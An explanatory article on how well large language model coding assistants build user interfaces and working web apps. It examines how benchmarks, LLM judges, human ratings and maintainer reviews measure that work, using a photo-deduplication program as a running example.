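# How far large language models can automate interface building, documentation and translation in software development

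## What is asked of a coding assistant, and how success is measured

A coding assistant is a program that writes and changes software at a person's request. Current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. Early versions finished the line a programmer was typing. People now ask for whole tasks, such as building a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, forms and pages through which a person uses a program; writing the manual; translating the text into another human language; or porting the code, which means rewriting it in another programming language. Researchers and companies measure how well assistants do these tasks in several ways, and the same work can score well on one measure and badly on another.

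### From continuing text to changing files

An LLM works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The training text includes a great deal of source code along with manuals, forum answers and translations, so the same procedure can produce a Python function or a Polish sentence, depending on the request. Current models first generate working notes in the same way. The procedure doesn't run the code, so a function can look just like the working ones in the training text and still be wrong.

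A model's context is everything it is given when it answers, including instructions, files, images and earlier messages. *The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how a prototype used context to create a chat. The prototype ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that simply continued text. It gave Codex a transcript containing a prewritten sample conversation between a user and a polite assistant named Socrates, the real conversation so far, and the user's new message. Codex then continued the transcript, and a stop marker kept it from writing the user's next message as well. The model retained nothing between messages, so the program sent the transcript again each time. Prompt and answer together could take up at most 4,096 tokens, around 3,000 English words. When a conversation exceeded that limit, the program dropped the oldest exchanges without notice,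 although the user could still see them on the screen.

With this conversational assistant, the user asks a question, reads the answer and asks again. The prototype could not run code or edit the user's files, so the user copied and pasted anything they wanted to keep.

A coding agent puts the same kind of model in a loop. The model can request a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, from which the model continues. If the code crashes, the context then includes the error message, and the model can write a fix without human help. Harnesses often load instruction files, commonly named AGENTS.md, in which the owners of a repository (the folder of code, documentation and history that makes up a project) write down their rules. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that unclear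 or conflicting instructions in such files can make the GPT-6 Astra model stop early. It also says the model tests its code thoroughly before finishing, sometimes more thoroughly than a small task needs.

Contexts have grown much larger. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, about 256 times what the 2023 prototype had. An agent that works for hours can still fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a shorter version and may lose a detail that matters later. InfoQ (2026) described an experimental feature of OpenAI's current coding agent, also named Codex, that lets the agent keep notes from one context to the next and search the old contexts.

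### One program, four jobs

Suppose someone has written a small Python program that finds and deletes duplicate photos. The user runs it from the command line by typing the program's name and a folder. The program computes a fingerprint from the contents of each photo, groups the photos whose fingerprints match, keeps the oldest file in each group and deletes the rest. It works, but nobody else in the programmer's family will use it. The programmer now wants four things from an assistant.

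The GUI is finished when a person can see the duplicates before anything is deleted, untick the ones to keep, and press a button that deletes exactly the ticked files. It also has to handle a folder of 40,000 photos and a photo that can't be deleted, so having the right buttons in the right places is far from enough.

A finished manual lets someone who has never seen the program clear out a folder without help. Every button name matches the screen, every step has the effect described, and the reader learns before pressing anything whether a deleted photo can be recovered.

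The Polish version covers the buttons, the error messages and the manual, in Polish that a native speaker would find natural. Some messages are harder to translate because their text changes when the program runs. The message "{count} photos deleted" contains a placeholder, which the program replaces with a number, and the Polish word for photos depends on that number (*2 zdjęcia*, but *5 zdjęć*). The single English message therefore needs several Polish versions, plus code that chooses between them.

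The port to Rust must do what the Python program does on every folder, including folders with damaged images and odd file names, and a Rust programmer must be able to maintain it. The old program can serve as an oracle, which is any means of determining whether an output is correct. A tester can run both versions on copies of the same folder and compare the resulting folders. The other jobs lack this advantage. For example, no existing program can check in the same way whether a manual is clear.

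### A draft, a correct draft, and work saved

When people ask whether an assistant "can do" one of these jobs, they may be asking whether it can produce a draft that looks finished at a glance, whether that draft is correct, or whether using the assistant saves work once someone has checked and repaired the draft.

An assistant's output can do well on one of these three questions and badly on another. A fluent Polish manual may include an instruction to press a button that does not exist. A Rust port may work perfectly and still take up a week of the developer's time, because the developer doesn't know Rust and has to find someone who can vouch for it. Conversely, a GUI with four bugs may save days for a developer who spots all four in ten minutes. A score on one question is weak evidence about the other two, and much of the confusion over coding assistants comes from treating it as strong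 evidence.

### What each measurement can miss

Automatic tests are the most common measure of correctness. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers collect tasks with tests into benchmarks, which are fixed sets with a scoring rule. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from the history of real repositories. The model must change the code so that new tests for a feature pass and existing functions keep working. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

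OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company had screened them automatically and then had five experienced engineers review each suspect one. Suppose the request for the photo program is "add a way to undo a deletion". A test can be too strict and fail good code because the function has a different name from the one in the original project. The request can also omit something that the hidden tests check, such as a thirty-day limit on undoing, or mislead by describing behavior that the tests contradict. All of these faults make a capable assistant look worse than it is. Thin tests make an assistant look better than it is, because if they restore only one photo, code that loses the second photo passes. The engineers picked thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the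 review that relied on AI agents.

Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up that benchmark partly because of contamination, which means that tasks or their solutions had appeared in training text, so a model could score by recalling them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July.

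For text and pictures, where there may be nothing to run, researchers often compute similarity to a reference, such as a professional's translation or a screenshot of the intended page. This is quick and repeatable, but the scores can be badly misleading about meaning. Suppose the reference sentence in a manual is "The program does not delete the oldest copy." A version without "not" keeps seven of the eight words but means the opposite. "Whichever photo has the earliest date stays where it is" is correct but shares only one word with the reference. Screenshot comparison has a similar weakness, since it can't detect that a button doesn't work.

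A rubric breaks the judgment into separate requirements. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a June 2026 benchmark that uses one. More than 20 maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) wrote tasks from their own repositories and specified what they would accept. Each task took them over 40 hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that requirements carry different weights, the score averages five attempts, and an attempt that fails any "blocker" gets zero. For the photo program, "never deletes the last remaining copy" would be a blocker. A rubric catches clumsy code that passes tests, but anything its writers left out doesn't affect the score. Cognition concedes that grading against a rubric is subjective, and had a researcher review every task by hand.

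An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, often applies the rubric. It can score thousands of manuals overnight, but it is prone to the kind of mistake it should catch. For example, it may give a high score to a confident description of a button that doesn't exist, because it hasn't been shown the program running.

Human ratings avoid that trap if the raters use the product, but they can end up measuring an impression. The 42 participants who tried Ross and colleagues' prototype were impressed by its answers and its potential to make them more productive, but they could not run any code in the test environment. Ratings and rubrics can also rank the same systems differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work. By rubric, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 66.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2%) and Google's Gemini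 4 Carbon (61.8%) are nearly tied. By Elo, a rating that rises with each head-to-head comparison a system wins, Opus 5.5 comes first with 1800 and Gemini 4 Carbon has 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means evaluators would prefer Opus 5.5's work in about three of four comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon, despite their similar rubric scores.

Acceptance by a maintainer comes closer to what a working project needs. A contributor sends a pull request, a proposed change to the repository, and the maintainer merges it or asks for more work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three well-known projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents without telling them who wrote the code. The study concentrated on changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these. Some of the rejected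 changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

That "half" already includes a correction for disagreement among maintainers. METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. So METR counted 68% as full marks, and an agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Acceptance is therefore a noisy measure. This test was also hard for the agents because they had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections.

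Time is the only one of these measures that bears directly on whether an assistant saves work, and the results depend heavily on the task. Ross and colleagues cite two early studies of GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. In one, most participants wanted to keep using it every day, yet they did not reliably finish faster or succeed more often. In the other, developers with Copilot built a web server 55% faster than developers without it. In early 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Timing usually stops when the developer calls the job done, so a bug that deletes someone's photos a month later doesn't affect the results. Researchers studying agents must also decide whether to count the agent's time or the person's,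 since a job that runs for six hours may take twenty minutes of a person's attention, most of it spent on checking.

### The models of December 2026

Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work is Claude Fable 5.2, but the company recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. Its coding agent is Claude Code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, both available in Codex. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the same month and describes it as its strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026). High scores do not guarantee smooth use. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reported that early testers saw the new OpenAI models get stuck in loops or stop before finishing the task. OpenAI replied that some of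 the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

Most published tests used models several months older than these. The newest model in METR's March 2026 study, for example, was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, while its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. A failure rate from a 2025 study therefore probably overstates how often a current model fails at the same task.

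## From a description or a picture to a screen layout

To build a GUI, an assistant first needs a layout that specifies which elements appear on the screen, where they go and how they look. The user can describe the layout in words or supply a picture or design file. Current models turn any of these into code that displays a plausible screen. They are less reliable at placing elements exactly, and they regularly produce screens that are hard to use for people who can't see well or can't use a mouse.

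### From the input to the screen

A written request reaches the model as tokens. For a picture, a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) cuts the image into small patches and converts each patch into numbers, which it processes alongside the tokens. A screenshot shows exactly how the result should look, but the model has to estimate the sizes and read the text from the image. A hand-drawn sketch shows how the elements are arranged and little else. A design file from a program such as Figma stores sizes, colors and text as data, so the model has less to estimate. *Athena* (2025) mentions Relay, a Figma plugin that exports interface code from such a file.

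The model also has to choose components, the standard parts of an interface. "Untick the ones to keep" calls for checkboxes, for example. Some systems make this a separate step. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) describes DesignCoder, which first arranges the elements of a picture in a tree in which the window contains a list, the list contains rows, and each row contains a photo and a checkbox. It then writes the code from the tree. DCGen cuts a screenshot into segments, writes code for each one and joins the results.

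For a web page, the code consists mainly of HTML, which gives the structure, and CSS, which gives the styling. One row of the photo program might look like this:

`<label><input type="checkbox" checked> IMG_2041.jpg</label>`

The label element links the file name to the checkbox, so clicking the name ticks or unticks the box, and a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud for blind users, announces the name with the box. A model could instead draw a small square with a tick mark next to the name. This version can look identical, but it needs extra code to do either of these things.

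A browser then renders the page by computing the position of every element and drawing the result. Up to this point, the model has written the code without an image of the result. If the harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context, the model can compare the page with the original or the request and correct the code.

Early multimodal models improved their pages only slightly when shown how they compared with the original. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models their generated page alongside the original and asked for improvements. OpenAI's GPT-4V raised the amount of matching content from 87.6% to 88.8%, while Google's model and the open ones didn't improve. *Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) achieved a larger gain by letting the model use the program as well as look at it. One agent plans the work, another opens the program and clicks through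 it, and a third repairs the code. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate on desktop programs rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. Methods that returned only text to the model, such as error messages, raised it by about three points.

### What a short request leaves open

Suppose the owner of the photo program writes, "Give it a window where I can see the duplicates and untick the ones I want to keep before anything is deleted." This request specifies more than it seems to, but the model still has to guess a lot.

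| Part of the window | What the request settles | What the model must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Checkboxes | One for each duplicate, ticked at the start | Whether the oldest copy, which the program keeps, also has one |
| Photos | The user can see them | Their size, and whether matching copies sit side by side |
| Deleting | Nothing happens until the user has had a chance to choose | The wording and place of the button, and whether a second question follows |
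| Choosing a folder | Nothing | A button in the window, or the command line as before |
| No duplicates found | Nothing | A message, or an empty window |
| Kind of program | It has a window | A desktop program, or a page in the browser |

The model tends to fill these gaps with whatever is common in similar programs. Many of the guesses are harmless, such as the one about the size of the photos. The guess about the oldest copy is dangerous, because a checkbox beside that copy lets the user delete every copy of a picture. A sketch would specify the layout, but if it shows a full window, it doesn't show what an empty one should look like.

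A few words about the user can change the design a model produces. Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, asked an OpenAI model to design one chat window for a technology student and another for a senior academic. The student's version had bright colors, small text fields and a language switch labeled "EN/PL". The academic's had larger text, calmer colors and the label "English/Polish". These are reasonable stereotypes, though the smaller text could be hard for a student to read too.

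Wrong guesses can also be useful if the user sees them early. In the dissertation *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff (2026) treats prototypes as a way for clients and developers to discover that they have understood a written requirement differently. Kolthoff develops two ways to produce a prototype quickly. One searches a collection of existing screens for ones that fit the description and turns the user's choice into an editable prototype. The other has an LLM generate a new screen, in some versions with retrieved examples or a round of self-criticism. Kolthoff also built an agent that operates the finished interface to check it against the written requirements. For the photo program, a quick prototype would show the owner the extra checkbox while it is still easy to remove.

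### Scoring a copy against the original

Researchers have mostly studied how well models reproduce a picture of an interface, because the result can be compared with the original. Tony Beltramelli's pix2code, an early system from 2017, used one neural network to process a screenshot and another to write a simplified description of the interface. It handled only a narrow range of simple designs. Si and colleagues later built Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real web pages with an average of 158 HTML elements each.

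Their scoring method works on screenshots of the two pages. Software detects the blocks of text in each and pairs them up so that the paired texts are as similar as possible overall. It then computes four scores:

- **Block match** is the area of all paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both pages. Missing blocks and invented ones both lower it.
- **Text** is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in both.
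- **Position** is 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centers of the blocks, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page.
- **Color** uses a standard formula for how different two colors look to people, applied to the color of the text.

Suppose a picture of the photo window has a heading with an area of 500 units, a status line of 300 and a "Delete" button of 200. The generated window has no status line, but the other two blocks are the right size. Across both windows, the matched blocks cover 1,400 of the 1,700 units, so block match is 0.82. If the button's center moves from 90% to 70% of the way across, its position score is 0.8. If the button reads "Deselect" instead of "Delete", the six shared characters are counted once in each word, so the text score is 12/14, or 0.86, even though the button has a completely different meaning.

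A fifth score compares the overall look of the two screenshots. The software covers the text in both, and a neural network called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. The closer the two lists, the higher the score.

Si and colleagues also asked people which of two generated pages was closer to the original. Together, the scores predicted 79.9% of the answers, with position and block match counting most. The text score had a negative weight, which the researchers attributed to people judging the layout and colors without reading closely. Human raters may therefore miss the "Deselect" button as well.

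All five scores depend on a static screenshot, so the real checkbox and the drawn square from the earlier example score the same if they look alike. The scores don't measure what happens when the window gets narrower, the folder holds 40,000 photos or someone presses Delete. The method also penalizes improvements on the original design. In a blind comparison on 100 pages, people judged GPT-4V's version better designed than the original in 64% of cases and good enough to replace it in 49%.

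The 2024 results are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93.0 for block match and 85.5 for position on the main set, but only 56.6 for block match on a harder set of 80 pages. *PrismaCoder* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 over the five scores for an open model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, compared with an average of 90.2 for GPT-4o in 2024. A version of PrismaCoder almost four times as large did about equally well, so further tests on the main set would probably reveal little about the best models.

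### When there is no original to match

Most people who ask for a software window don't have a finished picture of it. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that answers any question with a custom web page instead of formatted text. The model can use web search and image generation. An early version of its instructions, about 3,000 words long, told it to list around a dozen possible features, drop the weak ones and never include a control that does nothing. Small programs then repair common errors in the page.

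Raters compared pairs of results for 92 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare AI answers. They preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted answer 82.8% of the time. When the generated page was compared with one by a hired web developer, they preferred the developer's page in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated page in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. The paper's statement that the system is "at least comparable" to experts in half of cases counts those ties.

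This is a good result against a fairly modest standard. The developers were freelancers who received $100 to $130 per page and spent three to five hours on each, and the researchers didn't answer their follow-up questions. The freelancers could also use AI tools. Raters saw only finished pages, so the minute or two the system takes to generate one did not affect their ratings. The paper's examples include a fractal explorer and a memory game, and the fact that raters liked such pages is weak evidence about how well the system would build a tool that deletes files.

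The choice of model mattered more than the long instructions. Replacing the instructions with a minimal version lowered the score by 57 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that raters would prefer the page made with the full instructions only 58% of the time. The gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 291 points, equivalent to an 84% preference for the newer model. The older model's output contained errors in 29% of cases and the newer model's in none, although the researchers say errors still occur occasionally.

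Preferences reveal little about why a layout is good or bad. *SchemaGUI* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured placement directly. Its software generated written specifications for six kinds of window, including login forms, calculators and image editors, and a correct answer for each specification. Models had to reply with a list of commands, such as one that adds a button with specified coordinates, size and text.

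The best of the five models, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 99.6 out of 100 on English tasks for including the right components but 77.4 for geometry. The geometry score is based on the sum of the errors in a component's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, divided by the window's width plus its height. It also includes penalties for missing components, new overlaps and components that extend beyond the window. If none of those penalties applied, a score of 77.4 in an 800 by 600 pixel window would mean a combined error of about 320 pixels per component. Login forms, which have a few fields in a column, averaged 90.3 overall across the models. Calculators averaged 62.1, because a few wrong coordinates disrupt a dense grid of buttons.

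Letting the Qwen models write working notes first made the results worse. On English tasks, the largest model lost 9.7 points and the smallest lost 31.5. Dong and colleagues suspect that the extra text leads models away from the required format. Three people rated 1,200 of the windows, and their ranking of the five models closely matched the automatic ranking.

These were open models, well behind the strongest ones of 2026. The task was also harder in one respect than ordinary web work, where the code can specify four equal columns and the browser calculates the coordinates. The geometry result is most relevant to programs that require exact positions.

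Sawicki and colleagues' main experiment shows how much results can vary even with the same prompt. They asked three models for three interfaces of increasing complexity: a support chat, a panel for a repair team and a dashboard for managers. Each model made three versions of each, and three experts scored the 27 mockups without knowing which model had made them. The scores ranged from 39% to 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three chat windows got 74%, 62% and 39%. More complex interfaces did not consistently score lower. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did best on the repair panel, with 77% to 86%, and got 51% to 71% on the simpler chat.

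The experts praised the general arrangement but found incomplete translations, missing buttons and charts that didn't work. They were also unsure how interactive the mockups were meant to be, and so which faults to count. A button that does nothing is acceptable in a drawing but a serious fault in a working prototype, and the dashboard prompt, for instance, was for a "fully functional" mockup. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier and the study appeared in January 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the ambiguity in the request would be just as much of a problem for an assistant today.

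### Phones and desktop programs

Web pages have been studied most, but researchers have also tested other interfaces. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Right, Works Right*, gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 screenshots of 309 screens from 29 real phone apps, plus a description of how the screens connect. All 174 attempts produced a project that compiled, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged only 2.99 out of 5 for visual likeness.

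An LLM judge provided those ratings and also ranked the models' screens against one another. Wu and colleagues checked the rankings by hiding the original screenshot among the candidates and throwing out any ranking that didn't put it first. The models wrote web code, which the researchers displayed in a phone-sized browser window, so the study doesn't show how well models write native apps for iPhone or Android. *Athena* mentions a system that generates single screens in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit. Small panels that show information such as the weather are also difficult. *Widget2Code* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better on them than specialized ones but still produced inconsistent results.

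Liu and colleagues collected screenshots of 984 Linux desktop applications and blanked out the icons and pictures, which the models couldn't be expected to draw. The models had to rebuild the programs, and test scripts then clicked buttons, typed text and checked components, colors and layout. With PySide6, a Python toolkit for desktop windows, the best model working without the click-through system completed 27.0% of the tasks. *PlayCoder* (2026) presents another benchmark that includes desktop programs written with PySide and similar toolkits.

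The 27% isn't comparable with the scores above 90 on Design2Code, because a desktop task also requires the program to respond correctly. It is still a reason for the owner of the photo program to consider a web page, where there is more evidence that models can at least get the layout right.

### Layouts that some people can't use

A screen that looks right can still exclude people with disabilities. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites: course catalogs, meal planners and travel journals with charts. The agents used four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A script clicked through each site while three automatic checkers looked for violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard.

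None of the 90 sites met the accessibility guidelines, although 80 passed every functional test. Every site had text with too little contrast. The guidelines require a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between normal-sized text and its background, and mid-gray on white can fall below 3 to 1. A low-contrast color in a shared style affects every table, caption and button that uses it. On 58 sites, some controls lacked a proper name or role for screen readers, and 22 had parts that a keyboard user couldn't operate. On 36, at least one control had a hidden name that didn't include its visible text. If the photo program's button shows "Delete" but its hidden name is "Remove selected duplicates", someone who controls the computer by voice may say "click Delete" and get no response.

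The sites averaged 88 out of 100 on the researchers' accessibility score, but the average site still had 80 faulty elements. A large site can score well despite dozens of faults because the score depends on the proportion of faulty elements and the number of different rules broken. Automatic counts also don't closely match people's experience. Three blind testers reported ten, seven and five problems on a meal planner with 15 faulty elements, but only two or three each on a travel site with 25.

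Sonnet 5 had the best average and GPT-5.6 Sol the worst. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference. Accessibility came up in 39 of the 81 runs with readable working notes, but none of the 90 agents ran an accessibility check.

Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with a Skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. A general accessibility Skill raised the average score from 88.1 to 92.1. Another, with scripts for measuring contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4.0%. Neither Skill made any site fully accessible. The average score for working functions fell from 97.4 to 78.4 with the general Skill, but only to 94.3 with the contrast Skill. An agent that repairs the colors and labels of a finished window therefore needs to test the buttons again afterward.

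## Making the buttons, forms and pages work

Models from early 2026 often drew a convincing screen but left out much of the code that makes it respond to users. The best models of November 2026 pass more than 90% of functional tests when the request describes the behavior in words. There is much less evidence on how well they infer behavior that the request doesn't mention.

### From a click to a change on the screen

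Every click, key press or tick of a checkbox produces an event, a signal that something has happened to a particular element. The programmer attaches a handler, a function that the browser runs when the event occurs. In JavaScript, the language that controls behavior on web pages, one line does this for the photo program's Delete button:

`deleteButton.addEventListener("click", deleteTickedPhotos);`

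Without this line the button looks the same, but pressing it does nothing. A misspelled function name also disables the button, and can disable every button whose line comes later in the same file.

A handler usually changes the program's state, which is the data the program keeps between actions. The photo window's state includes the list of duplicates and the user's ticks. If the user unticks three of twelve photos and the button still reads "Delete 12 photos", some part of the code is using an old copy of the state. The fault is small if only the label is out of date, but serious if the handler also uses the old list, because it would delete the three photos the user unticked.

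*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts state by how much of the app needs it. A single component can store whether its menu is open. A filter and the list it filters have to share state. Keeping a shopping cart's contents when the user moves to another page is harder, because many web apps discard a page's components and their state when the user leaves. The contents therefore have to be kept in a store outside any page. Reloading the page usually empties that store too, unless the code has saved a copy in the browser's storage or in a database on a server.

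Forms also need validation, which means checking what the user enters before acting on it. A check in the browser can quickly show an error, for example when the user enters February 31 as a date. The server has to check again, because anyone can send it a request without using the form. If the photo program runs as a web page, its server should reject any request to delete a file outside the chosen folder.

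Three versions of the Delete button can look identical. One has no handler, so clicking it does nothing. Another removes the ticked photos from the list on the screen but leaves the files on the disk. The third deletes the files, waits for the result, and keeps a photo in the list if its deletion failed.

The same thing happens between pages. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop with a list of products and a page for each one. A model may draw both pages correctly but fail to connect them, so clicking a product does nothing or opens the wrong page.

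### Inferring behavior from screenshots

Chen and colleagues tested whether models could work out an application's behavior from screenshots alone. They chose 95 web applications from 4,254 open-source projects and collected 600 screenshots of them. A model received 3 to 14 screenshots of one application, with no description of what any control did, and had to write a working application that reproduced the screenshots.

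The model first listed the files it would need and then wrote each one. Software then built the application, turning the source code into a form the browser could run, and opened its home page. If this failed, the model received the error messages and could try up to three times to fix them. An appearance score much like Design2Code's then measured how closely the pages matched the originals.

For the interaction score, two experts looked at the original screenshots and noted which of seven kinds of interaction they implied: switches, expanding sections, operations on lists, editing of records, form validation, notifications, and state kept across pages. The score for one application is:

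`100 × sum of (y × min(g, s) × r) / sum of s`

Here *s* is the reach of the state that the screenshots imply (1 for local, 2 for shared and 3 for state kept across pages), and *g* is the reach the model built, on the same scale. The value of *y* is 1 if the generated application includes that kind of interaction and 0 if it doesn't, and *r* is 1 if the interaction works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0 if it fails. Taking the smaller of *g* and *s* means a model gets no extra credit for building more than the screenshots imply.

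A small shop with three interactions would score as follows:

| Interaction | Implied reach (*s*) | Built reach (*g*) | Result (*r*) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch for dark colors works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A product list can be searched but not sorted | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A cart should persist across pages but works on one page only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shop earns 3 of 6 possible points, for a score of 50. A model's overall score is the average over all 95 applications. An application that still doesn't build after the repairs gets zero.

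| Model | Built at first attempt | Built after repairs | Appearance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 100% | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.7% | 76.8% | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.6% | 82.1% | 58.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 97.9% | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 83.2% | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.2% | 52.6% | 33.2 | 4.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best-looking applications, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 times as high on interaction. In one online shop, the researchers pressed "Add to Cart" twice and then opened the cart page. Claude's version updated the counter and carried the items over to the cart page, while Gemini's did neither, although it looked closer to the original.

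Failed builds explain most of the differences in the models' appearance scores. Among applications that did build, all six models scored between 63.0 and 74.8 for appearance. Failed builds explain little of the gap in interaction, since leaving them out raises Gemini's score only from 8.1 to 8.3 and GPT-5.4's from 6.9 to 8.3. Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as using an icon that doesn't exist or overwriting files the researchers had supplied.

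The models were weakest at keeping state across pages. Claude scored 15.8 on this, and the other five models scored between 1.8 and 3.5. Administrative applications, in which staff typically manage records, had the lowest average interaction score of the four types, at 8.6. Sites that mainly present content averaged 26.1.

The interaction scores come from an LLM judge, GPT-6 Luna, which read the code and looked at screenshots but never operated the applications. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by having people use all six models' versions of 45 of the applications. Where the judge and the people both found an interaction, they agreed 81.8% of the time on how well it worked. The two methods ranked the models in the same order, and their scores for each model differed by 1.57 points on average. The weights of 1, 2 and 3 are somewhat arbitrary, but giving every interaction equal weight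 didn't change the order. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, though the judge's verdict on any single button is less so.

The low scores are harder to interpret. A model that copies a search box without making it work may be unable to write the search code, or it may have taken the request to reproduce the screenshots literally. The models also couldn't open the finished application and find buttons that didn't work, because the procedure showed them only build errors.

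### When the request describes the behavior

Other benchmarks include a description of what the application should do. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests for websites, written with help from GPT-4o, and 647 tests, each consisting of an action and its expected result. Even with clear descriptions, the best combination tested as of May 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 model in a harness called Bolt.diy, passed only 27.8% of the tests.

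He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, combined pictures with written descriptions. Their benchmark has 100 static pages, 66 interactive sites with several pages, and 27 full-stack sites, which also need a server and saved data. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models in the main comparison, passed 66.7% of the tests on interactive sites and 57.6% on full-stack ones. On the full-stack sites, its results depended on the kind of function:

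| Function | Tests passed by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Moving between pages | 66.3% |
| Logging in and permissions | 61.8% |
| Feedback on the screen | 56.4% |
| Searching, filtering and sorting | 55.6% |
| Forms | 49.2% |
| Creating, editing and deleting records | 43.6% |
| Managing state | 43.2% |
| Handling files and media | 33.3% |

Models thus had trouble with state even when they had the site's requirements. In a study by He and colleagues, stronger models could produce nearly complete projects but still failed to save some data or left the page and the server with different versions of it. Models also tended to handle the usual case and skip the exceptions. In the photo program, that would mean handling the deletion of an ordinary photo but not of one that another program has locked.

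Pan and colleagues used the same benchmark to locate the failures. They ran Claude Code with five models and counted only the tests in which the tester could find and use the first control. Of these tests, 53.6% of those on interactive sites still failed, as did 69.3% of those on full-stack sites. The fault in these cases lay somewhere behind the first control.

Their remedy, a system called VisStateCoder, makes a map before writing any code. The map links each control to the action it starts, the page it should open and the file that will contain the code. With this system, the same failure rates were 22.2% and 44.4%. It never clicks anything while building, so the improvement doesn't come from finding and repairing dead buttons. The benefit depended on the model and the task. On interactive sites, the map raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of passed tests from 24.8% to 57.5%, but GPT-5.1's only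 from 76.9% to 80.9%. On full-stack sites, GPT-5.1's share rose much more, from 21.3% to 50.8%.

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 written requests for pages, including games, tools and simulations. An LLM judge scored how well each page worked and how it looked. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall scores, 83.3 out of 100 when working as an agent and 84.2 when writing a single file in one reply. The benchmark has no servers or databases, which removes some of the hardest work in Vision2Web. Its scores are a judge's overall impression, so 83 doesn't mean 83% of the functions worked.

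Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) is closer to what a client would ordinarily ask a developer to build. Each request describes a complete web application in under a page of nontechnical language. One request is for a site where users can post short messages, follow one another, run searches and like posts. The model has up to five hours to build the application and can open it in a browser.

Three of the models in UI2App appear in other benchmarks as well:

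| Benchmark | What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI2App, interaction | Screenshots only | 6.9 | 8.1 | 36.8 |
| Vision2Web, full-stack tests | Pictures and written requirements | 28.6 | 17.0 | 48.6 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Written description | 67.4 | 32.0 | 51.5 |
| Cookie-Bench, function of interactive pages | Written description | 80.5 | 70.8 | Not tested |

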